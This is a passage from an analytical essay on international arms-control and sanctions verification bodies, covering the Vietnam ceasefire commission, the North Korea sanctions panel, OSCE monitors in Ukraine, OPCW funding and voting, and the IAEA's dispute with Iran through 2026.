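The 1954 ceasefire in Vietnam came a year after the Korean one and had a different design. It drew a provisional military line and regrouped the two armies on either side of it ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam*, 1954). To supervise this, the Geneva Conference set up a three-country commission, usually called the International Control Commission. Canada leaned towards the West, Poland belonged to the Soviet bloc, and India, which was in neither camp, chaired it.

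The commission had three members and most recommendations needed only a majority, so it could not split evenly as the Korean one had. But Time reported that the members had to be unanimous on violations that might restart the fighting, which gave each of them a veto. If a party ignored a recommendation, the matter went back to the governments that had attended the Geneva Conference.

According to the Government of Canada's official history of its mission, *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, the commission had seven fixed teams in the North and seven in the South, each with two members from each country. These teams could not leave their assigned areas, and the mobile teams that were supposed to cover the gaps never worked as intended.

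The fixed teams acted only when unanimous, although the ceasefire agreement let the commission itself decide most matters by majority. By the time all three delegations had agreed to inspect a ship, it had usually been unloaded. Both Vietnamese governments also kept inspectors away from ports and airfields when illegal cargo was due, and the teams never found anything.

The same commission had done well at other tasks. Within a year it had overseen the withdrawal of French forces and the transfer of power to the two governments. The Canadian account attributes the difference to the fact that the parties agreed on these steps but disagreed about weapons. It also admits that none of the three member states, Canada included, was fully neutral.

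The majority rule did allow the commission to reach findings. In a special report of 2 June 1962, India and Canada found that North Vietnam had sent armed personnel and weapons to the South, and that South Vietnam had accepted more American military aid than the ceasefire allowed. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report lists a Polish dissent, an Indian reply to that dissent, and two letters protesting that the authorities in both North and South had not cooperated with inspections. In February 1965, India sided with Poland in a report on American air raids on the North, and Canada dissented.

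India's vote decided both reports. When two members consistently support opposite sides, a majority finding is only as accurate as the third member's judgement. If India had weighed the evidence correctly nine times out of ten, the commission's majority would have been right equally often. If the commission had required unanimity, the same three countries would never have found against either side.

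The 1962 report went to the co-chairs of the Geneva Conference, Britain and the Soviet Union, which were in opposing camps. North Vietnam expelled the fixed teams in 1965, saying it could not protect them from American attacks.

Comparing the two commissions suggests that composition was only part of the problem. Neither kept weapons out, although the Vietnam commission, unlike the Korean one, had a member to break ties. In both cases, the governments being inspected wanted the weapons and controlled the ports. India's vote produced a public record of some value, which the Korean commission never managed, but it did not give inspectors access to the ports.

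In January 1973 negotiators returned to an even split, giving the new Vietnam commission two communist members, Hungary and Poland, and two non-communist ones, Canada and Indonesia. Canada joined on condition that it could leave if the commission proved ineffective, and it left that July.

### The panel on North Korea

A body can still lose its mandate when its members agree. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea restrict the country's trade in weapons, fuel and many other goods. In 2009 the Council created a Panel of Experts to report on how well states were applying them. The panel had eight experts, including one from each of the Council's five permanent members. It worked from shipping records, satellite images, bank data and governments' replies to its letters, and could not inspect anything in North Korea.

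The experts' governments tried to influence what the panel wrote. In 2018 the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that described Russian violations. But the experts usually managed to publish, and other states could not easily dismiss a report as American propaganda when Chinese and Russian experts had helped write it.

The panel's mandate ran for about a year at a time. On 28 March 2024, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. The panel closed at the end of April. Russia had wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions themselves, and argued that the panel's work was no longer objective.

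Russia also had a more immediate interest. By then several governments were accusing it of acquiring missiles from North Korea and firing them at Ukraine, in breach of an arms embargo that it had voted for. The panel's experts concluded in one of their last reports that missile debris found in the city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon.

Russia could end the panel alone with its veto because the panel's mandate would expire unless the Council renewed it. The sanctions have no end date, so Russia could not lift them without persuading the United States, Britain and France. If the Council had created the panel without a time limit, any one of those three could have vetoed an attempt to end it.

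In October 2024 the United States and ten of its allies and close partners, including South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, the subject on which a panel with a Russian member would have found it hardest to agree.

The new team can draw on intelligence from its member governments, and no hostile government can edit its reports or end its work. But it has lost some of the panel's standing. The Security Council had urged every state to cooperate with the panel, so a shipping registry in Africa or a bank regulator in Asia treated its questions as requests from the UN, whereas the new team's questions come from eleven governments. Because its reports don't come from a UN body, a state that would rather not act on them can dismiss them as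 one side's view. The loss of access was smaller, since the panel had never been inside North Korea and China had often given it little help.

### The monitors in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) decides by consensus, so any of its 57 states can block a decision, a power that only the five permanent members have in the Security Council. In March 2014, after Russian troops had entered Crimea, all OSCE members, including Russia, agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. The monitors later watched the ceasefire in the east of the country, where Russia supported armed separatists.

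The monitors published daily reports that counted explosions and listed the checkpoints where armed men had turned them back. Most of these refusals happened in areas the Ukrainian government did not control. Because states had created the mission by consensus, its reports mostly described what the monitors saw and heard and avoided saying who had broken the ceasefire. This made the mission less useful for assigning blame, but it was probably also why Russia kept agreeing to renew it for eight years.

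Russia withdrew its support in stages. A smaller OSCE mission at two Russian border crossings closed in September 2021 because Russia would not extend it. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the full-scale invasion, Russia blocked the renewal of the main mission. The invasion had already ended what remained of the ceasefire, so this decision mattered less than the North Korea veto. The earlier closure is more revealing because it removed observers from crossings where they might have seen soldiers or supplies entering Ukraine, while Russia still denied being a party to the war.

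The OSCE has one procedure that does not need consensus. Under its Moscow Mechanism, adopted in 1991, a group of ten states can send a few experts to investigate human rights in another member state without that state's consent. In March 2022, 45 states used it to examine the conduct of the war in Ukraine. The experts could not inspect Russian-held territory, but they could still publish findings in the OSCE's name because Russia had accepted the procedure long before it had a reason to object.

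### Paying for inspectors

No single member can veto the OPCW's budget. Under the budget decision for 2026–2027 (OPCW, 2025), the Executive Council considers a draft and submits it to the Conference of all parties. If the Conference cannot reach consensus, it can adopt the budget by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Each party's share follows the United Nations scale, according to the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025). On that scale, the United States pays 22%, China about 20% and Russia about 2%.

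Russia tried to use the budget to stop an investigation. In June 2018, after a Russian veto had ended an earlier inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, the parties voted to let OPCW staff identify those responsible. Russia and Iran then forced the first vote on an OPCW budget, according to Evenimentul Zilei's *Atacuri chimice în Siria?*. They lost, and in 2019 Russia opposed the next budget because it again paid for the investigators. Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* (2019) reported that the budget passed by 106 votes to 19. With 125 votes cast, Russia would have needed 42 votes against the budget to block it.

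The Russian ambassador also objected to funding the team through voluntary donations, arguing that donors would be hiring investigators to reach conclusions that suited them. That is a fair worry about any inspectorate that depends on donations, but Russia opposed regular funding as well, so no way of paying for the team would have satisfied it. Sputnik reported that the Russian foreign ministry had also announced that Russia would withhold part of its dues, but Russia's share was only about 2%, so this could not do much damage.

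A large contributor can disrupt a monitoring body's work by not paying its dues. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties that about €20 million of that year's dues, roughly a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that she had asked every division to pause its operational work from the start of December and review its plans for 2027. Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026), whose headline attributes the crisis mainly to unpaid US contributions, put the full budget at €83 million.

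Dallafior blamed the shortfall mainly on the OPCW's "largest payer", which she did not name. Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that by October the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). If nothing more had arrived by late November, the United States owed about €13.6 million, or two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve.

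The pause affected work that the United States had supported for years. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government had never declared. The OPCW was preparing to destroy them, and Dallafior listed deployments to Syria among the activities she was pausing.

Donations could not cover the shortfall. Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026), but both gifts were earmarked for areas such as Syria and training. Together they came to less than a tenth of the shortfall. Even projects with their own donors need the OPCW's permanent staff, and Dallafior's pause included activities partly funded by voluntary contributions.

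Nothing suggests that the United States stopped paying the OPCW because they disagreed about chemical weapons. The US State Department declined to discuss specific payments and said that it valued both the OPCW's mission and the efficient use of its budget. The United States was also behind on payments to other international organizations. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* describes shortfalls in the UN's own budgets since at least 2019, which the Secretary-General attributed to late or missing payments, particularly from the United States. The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* reported US arrears at the World Trade Organization as well.

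The OPCW's crisis counts against the claim that verification bodies fail because their members' aims diverge. A member that shares a body's purpose can disable it through indifference or a general policy of paying less, and has done more harm this way than Russia did through deliberate opposition. The Chemical Weapons Convention does little to discourage late payment, since a party loses its vote only when its arrears reach the total of its dues for the previous two years.

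### How many votes it takes to stop a decision

The bodies described here differ greatly in how many members it takes to prevent a decision.

| Body | Rule | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Korean commission | More votes for than against, no casting vote | Two of 4 members |
| Vietnam commission, gravest violations | Unanimity | Any of 3 members |
| Vietnam commission, most other matters | Majority | Two of 3 members |
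| OSCE | Consensus | Any of 57 states |
| UN Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Any of 5 permanent members, or 7 members withholding support |
| OPCW Conference | Two-thirds of those voting | More than a third of those voting |

Rivals will join a body that requires unanimity. Russia would not have admitted OSCE monitors to eastern Ukraine on terms that let other states decide what the monitors did there. When such a body does make a finding, it is hard to call it biased, because the accused state's friends have endorsed it. But any member can block a finding against itself.

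Membership matters more under majority rule. Suppose that ten of the 41 states on the OPCW's Executive Council will always vote to condemn a certain government, ten will always protect it, and the other 21 will judge the evidence. A compliance finding needs 28 votes, so 18 of the 21 must be convinced. If the protectors take three seats from the undecided group, all 18 remaining undecided states must agree. If they take a fourth, a finding is impossible whatever the evidence, so elections to the Council can settle a case before anyone has looked at it.

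Russia lost its seat on the Council in 2023, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed. It has failed to regain the seat every year since. It received 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, when Poland won 117 and Estonia 111, according to TASS (2026). As there were two seats to fill, at least 137 states must have voted, so no more than about a third of them supported Russia.

Losing one of the Council's 41 seats had little effect on voting, since Russia never had a veto there. It had more effect on how Russia describes the OPCW. Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, said after the vote that members were being prevented from freely choosing the Council, and that some states were using the organisation to impose their own interests, according to another TASS (2026) report. The result is weak evidence for the first complaint, because most of the voters chose another country. The Convention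 gives every party a right to serve in rotation, and gives Russia no permanent seat. But a government that expects to lose every vote has less reason to answer inspectors' questions or accept their reports.

Laos shares Russia's discomfort. The Trench's *OPCW*, a record of the parties' 2021 conference, quotes the Laotian delegation, which abstained on the annual report to reject its paragraphs about the team that investigates attacks in Syria. Laos said it did not accept the team as an established fact. A majority that creates an investigative team against a minority's wishes cannot make that minority accept the team's findings.

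### Leaving the judgement to the staff

The parties could also let technical staff decide each case instead of voting on it. The OPCW's investigators in Syria come close to this, since they name those responsible without asking the Council to approve their conclusions. Ifft argues that most of the world will find the conclusions of a respected international body more credible than those of any single country. He adds that such a body must also be free to report that it found no evidence of an alleged violation. If governments want staff to report only violations, the staff will soon lose credibility.

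Members who dislike a conclusion can attack the people who reached it. In 2019 WikiLeaks published internal OPCW documents that cast doubt on the organisation's report about a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Director-General defended the report, and Russia used the controversy to argue that sponsors had bought the result. Staff also depend on governments for their appointment and pay. At the World Trade Organization, a losing government cannot veto a ruling, but any member can block the appointment of appeals judges because appointments require consensus. The United States has done so, leaving the appeals court unable to work since 2019.

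The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, gives its monitoring body a more modest role. A network designed to have 337 facilities worldwide sends data to a centre in Vienna, where staff analyse them for any party that asks but do not decide whether an explosion broke the treaty. A small state can get expert help to read the signals, and a rival has no official verdict to veto, although it can still dispute what the data mean. This approach works best where the evidence comes from instruments that run continuously. It would have helped less at Uiju, where the evidence was in a log book that somebody had to agree to hand over.

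## What happens after a violation is found

A government may gain from breaking a treaty even if inspectors catch it, because the other parties may do nothing. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in the January 1961 Foreign Affairs article "After Detection—What?". Diplomats were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting the next step. He argued that even a very good inspection system would not deter a government that expected to discourage, circumvent or absorb the other side's reaction. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reassesses the argument forty years later.

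Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also doubted that the injured state would keep up economic or political sanctions, since it might value other policies more than responding to a past violation.

Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. A state could restore the balance by building the weapons it would have had without the treaty. He thought this was a weak deterrent, because a violator could gain by cheating and would lose nothing if caught. Or the state could arm until the violator was worse off than before the treaty. This would deter more, but the state would have to spend more on its military and risk a faster arms race.

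Restoring the balance takes away only the benefits the violator got from the treaty. As in the repeated game described earlier, this deters only a party that values those benefits. Iklé's harsher measures are therefore needed mainly for parties that care little about losing the treaty.

### What each response costs

A threat to punish costs little if it works, because no one has to carry it out. Punishing an actual violation costs money and may not reverse it. The main benefit is that other governments see the penalty and comply better, but every party gets that benefit whether or not it helped to pay.

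| Response | What the violator may lose | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Reputation and the trust of other parties | The accuser, which may have to reveal its sources |
| Loss of rights | Votes, technical help or a seat on the body | The body, which may lose contact with the member it most needs to watch |
| Sanctions | Trade, investment and assets abroad | Its trading partners and its own population |
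| Reciprocal withdrawal | The other parties' restraint | Every party that valued the limit, including those that complied |
| Force | Facilities, equipment and lives | The attacker, civilians, and inspectors who have to leave |

Even a mild response can provoke a violator without weakening it. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board suspended non-medical technical assistance to North Korea, and three days later North Korea left the Agency. In November 2024 Iran answered a critical Board resolution by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

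Roberts adds that a violation may threaten only a few of a treaty's members. Middle Eastern parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian parties took little interest in Iraq's. Governments that don't want to act can also dispute the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. Roberts thinks this failure damaged American credibility for years, but he suspects that some governments found it easier to argue about evidence than to help impose penalties.

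### Iran and the 2015 deal

Four of the five responses in the table have featured in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme since 2015, and Iran itself used one of them.

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67% ceiling on enrichment, in return for relief from sanctions. It also let inspectors monitor things that ordinary safeguards do not cover, such as the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began monitoring the deal in January 2016, and on 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving it (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The United States then reimposed its own sanctions.

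On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the United States withdrew from the deal, Iran began abandoning its commitments one at a time. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying out the deal altogether, including the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and says it cannot restore it.

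Iran's cuts were a form of reciprocal withdrawal. Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year after the United States left, so it presumably preferred the deal to no deal, at least while it hoped to get the sanctions relief back. The Trump administration preferred no deal to this one, although it said it wanted a stricter replacement. Iran also had security reasons for the cuts. Its parliament ordered the 2021 cuts in December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which Iran blamed on Israel.

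### The finding and the strikes

The IAEA's ordinary safeguards continued. Under them, inspectors had spent years asking about uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, and on 31 May 2025 the Agency reported on four of these sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the Agency's report gave clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations, but no evidence of a current secret weapons programme.

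On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant, its fourth, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the attacks had badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

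The Agency stopped inspecting, with Iran's agreement, when the bombing began. By the end of June the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

Israel must have begun planning the attack before the Board's finding, because it could hardly have planned such a campaign in a day. The finding may still have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify. Either way, other governments under investigation could see that bombing began the day after a formal finding.

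### Cairo and the snapback

On 9 September 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Their talks had covered all facilities in Iran (UN News, 2025). According to *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report published by Castanet, Iran then let inspectors into undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor, but kept them out of the bombed ones.

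Britain, France and Germany had by then started the procedure known as snapback. The negotiators of the 2015 deal had expected that Russia or China might one day protect Iran in the Security Council, where new sanctions need nine votes and no veto. Under Resolution 2231, by which the Council endorsed the deal, any participant could therefore trigger the return of the old sanctions by complaining of serious non-performance. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them.

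The three European governments made their complaint on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles.

Snapback avoided the veto, but it could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions. Both argue that the old resolutions did not legally return because the European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. The United States had met a similar refusal in 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen Council members objected, including its European allies. UN sanctions depend on each state's customs officers and banks to enforce them, so a large trading partner that regards the sanctions as void can greatly weaken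 them.

Iran responded by halting the Cairo arrangement, although inspectors were still travelling to undamaged sites in November. On 20 November the Board told Iran to report "without delay" on its uranium and its bombed facilities. The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster funded by the US government. Iran declared the arrangement terminated the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that the IAEA had already reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the arrangement. The sanctions and the resolution may have ended an arrangement that Iran never meant to apply to the bombed sites.

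### The 2026 war and the referral

In February 2026 the IAEA asked to visit a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, because satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance. Iran refused. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more.

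The two sides came close to a settlement on 17 June, when Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum. Under its terms, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site with the IAEA watching, as part of a final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), said the United States had broken the memorandum after three weeks by resuming its attacks.

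The IAEA's Statute required the Board to report its June 2025 finding against Iran to the Security Council, but the Board did not vote to do so until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the resolution's four Western sponsors count five meetings at which the Board delayed the referral to give Iran more time. Iklé had predicted this sort of hesitation, reasoning that an injured party may have other plans that a penalty would disturb. The delay was reasonable while negotiations seemed possible, because a referral could have given Iran a reason to leave them.

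The IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council changed little, because the Council was already receiving the agency's reports on Iran, and because Russia and China could veto any new penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

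After the Board's earlier referral of Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then passed a series of sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for each set of sanctions. The voting rules have not changed since then, so they cannot explain why the Council acted on the 2006 referral but was unlikely to act on the later one.

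Grossi reported again on 13 November 2026. According to the Persian text published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site, inspectors had done their usual work at Bushehr in September and October, but Iran had refused every other visit they had requested. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Grossi had suggested to the Security Council in October that revisiting the Cairo arrangement might help, and he now asked Iran to consider gradual technical steps. Iran had written on 3 November that normal inspections were impossible while the US president was openly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities.

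### How much uranium does Iran have?

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the first attacks began. News reports often give this figure as Iran's current stockpile.

The Agency had put the stock at 408.6 kg in mid-May 2025, and inspectors continued to check production until 12 June. The Agency had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg total and estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's own information and the plants' past output.

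If enriched further, this uranium would be enough for about ten bombs. The 440.9 kg, enriched to 60%, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA's significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, is 25 kg.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the stock since. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and some may have leaked from damaged containers. Iran may also have moved some of it or enriched some further. On the day of the first attack, Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, and Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. The 440.9 kg is not a reliable maximum, because the IAEA cannot rule out new production, though Araghchi said in November 2025 that enrichment had stopped because of the damage. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters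 report, says the IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site.

If inspectors return, measuring what they find may not be enough to account for Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. If they found 300 kg, the missing 140.9 kg would contain about 85 kg of uranium-235, enough for three bombs. Iran could say that the bombing had destroyed it, and inspectors would have to excavate collapsed tunnels to check.

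Libnanews (2026) stresses that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. Without verification, though, the IAEA cannot reassure anyone. Before June 2025, its inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. The strikes that month severely damaged plants the inspectors had been monitoring and ended most of that monitoring.

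### Two accounts of the lost access

Western governments describe Iran's refusal as stonewalling. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States acknowledge in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, a statement published by the British foreign ministry in 2026, that safety concerns have affected inspections. But they argue that Iran can still host inspectors when it sees an advantage, as it does at Bushehr.

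Iran says it cannot comply. Najafi told the Board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", and that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend an obligation in such circumstances. He pointed out that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. Tehran also says the inspections are meant to find out how much damage the bombing did, according to Radio Farda. If an inspector reported that a certain tunnel still held uranium, the United States and Israel would know what to bomb next. In November 2026 Iran, Russia and China jointly said that full inspections would require an end to the attacks and credible assurances against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

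After two rounds of bombing, Iran understandably fears helping its attackers. The United States made that fear worse by offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

Other parts of Iran's case are weaker. The Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the alleged non-compliance resulted from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But the Board made its finding the day before the first attack, and the finding concerned questions Iran had left unanswered since 2019. Najafi's claim that Iran has never suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. In addition, not every request requires inspectors to enter a damaged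 building. The IAEA offered to go through the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, and as of November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was. Iran may fear that revealing the location would invite another strike, but it would then be withholding information it could supply.

The timing of each loss helps to separate Iran's aims from the effects of the attacks.

| What inspectors lost | When | Likely cause |
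|---|---|---|
| Answers about uranium at undeclared sites | From 2019 | Iran's choice, before any air strikes |
| The Additional Protocol and access to centrifuge workshops | February 2021 | Iran's response to the US exit and to the killing of Fakhrizadeh |
| Access to the bombed facilities | June 2025 | The attacks at first, then Iran's refusal |
| Access to undamaged sites other than Bushehr | June 2025; partly restored that autumn, then lost again in February 2026 | The attacks at first, then fear of more, bargaining, or both |

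The last row is the hardest to interpret. Of the 22 facilities that Iran has declared, 13 were undamaged in the 2025 attacks, and the IAEA inspected several of them that autumn. After the attacks of February 2026, Iran reopened only Bushehr to inspectors. It may have concluded that no site was safe, or it may be withholding access so it can trade it for an end to the war.

The attacks also made Iran's refusal less informative, because almost any government would hide its most valuable material from an enemy that had just bombed it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in peacetime a government with nothing to hide would refuse a visit 20% of the time, and one with a secret stock 80% of the time. A refusal would then multiply the odds of a secret stock by four. If the figures after the bombing were 90% and 95%, a refusal would hardly change the odds. Outsiders can therefore learn more about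 Iran's aims from what it did before June 2025 than from what it has done since.

### Leaving the treaty

A party facing a penalty can also leave the treaty. Most treaties allow withdrawal, because governments would be reluctant to join otherwise. Under Article X of the NPT, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

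North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors took samples that contradicted this declaration. Americium slowly builds up in plutonium after separation, so inspectors could use the amount to estimate when the separation took place. The samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel. The IAEA could not tell whether North Korea had hidden a few grams or several kilograms.

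In February 1993 the Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and in March gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Board found it in non-compliance and told the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China abstained from the Council's vote. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice period ended. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, believed sanctions had played an important part in this, although the Council had imposed none by then.

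The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced it would leave the NPT the next day, claiming it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993. The Board again reported North Korea to the Council, which again imposed no penalty. The Council imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. In 2024 Russia ended the panel that monitored those sanctions.

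Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, even though it had reported its emissions openly and had no hostile relations with the other parties. It had promised to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. By 2009, according to its own published figures, they were about 17% above that level. The Protocol's compliance committee could impose penalties. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%, and lost the right to sell emission permits.

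In December 2011 Canada gave a year's notice that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting Canada's target would mean buying about 14 billion Canadian dollars' worth of permits, and that the Protocol did not bind the two largest emitters, China and the United States. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended and well before the compliance committee could have judged Canada's result. The penalty may not have worried the government much, because it would have applied in the next period, for which Canada had already refused to accept a target. But leaving spared the government a formal finding that it had broken its promise, and the choice between paying for permits and openly refusing to.

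Monitoring worked in both cases. Inspectors needed only a few samples to catch North Korea, and Canada reported its own failure. Hostility alone doesn't explain both exits, since Canada was on good terms with most of the other parties.

A party will leave a treaty if the penalty for a violation would hurt it more than leaving would, and making the penalty heavier won't change that. Other governments can make leaving more damaging, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did by refusing to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Canada faced no such measures when it left the Kyoto Protocol. The Security Council can sanction a state whether or not it belongs to a treaty, and it eventually sanctioned North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it did so more than three years after the withdrawal, when North Korea already had a nuclear weapon.

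Iran has stayed in the NPT but keeps most inspectors out, arguing that it is only temporarily unable to perform its duties. Its reliance on Russian fuel for Bushehr, the one plant it has kept open to inspectors, may help explain why it stays. Russia built the plant and supplies its fuel, and the NPT forbids Russia to send that fuel to a country without nuclear weapons unless the fuel is under IAEA safeguards. Iran would risk losing that fuel if it closed Bushehr to inspectors, but it faces no comparable loss for closing the tunnels at Isfahan.

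## What changes when a party's aims change and the treaty does not

Following one country under one treaty while its aims change is more useful than comparing Iran, North Korea and Canada, which differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference mattered. Syria comes close to such an experiment, because a new government took power in December 2024 and inherited the same chemical weapons treaty and the same inspectors. The change went the other way with the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which worked for decades and then stopped working, although nobody had rewritten the inspection rules of the last one.

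### Syria under Assad

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus. The US government estimated that more than 1,400 people died. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons.

Bashar al-Assad's government told the OPCW that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to Associated Press (2026). It also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 ships had carried the last of them out of the country during a civil war. Assad was probably still interested in chemical weapons, but keeping the stock risked an American attack. An outside penalty like that can influence even a party that would prefer no limit at all. The threat worked best, however, on weapons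 that foreign governments knew about.

OPCW analysts soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. Some samples contained traces of agents that Syria had not declared at the sampled sites. By the time Assad fell, the analysts had raised 26 issues with his government and settled only seven.

Chemical attacks also continued, mostly with chlorine. Because chlorine has many ordinary uses, a state may keep it without declaring it, but the Convention bans its use as a weapon. From 2014 an OPCW team investigated whether attacks had taken place, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW to name the attackers. The investigators blamed the armed group Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent, and the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack on the town of Khan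 Shaykhun in April 2017.

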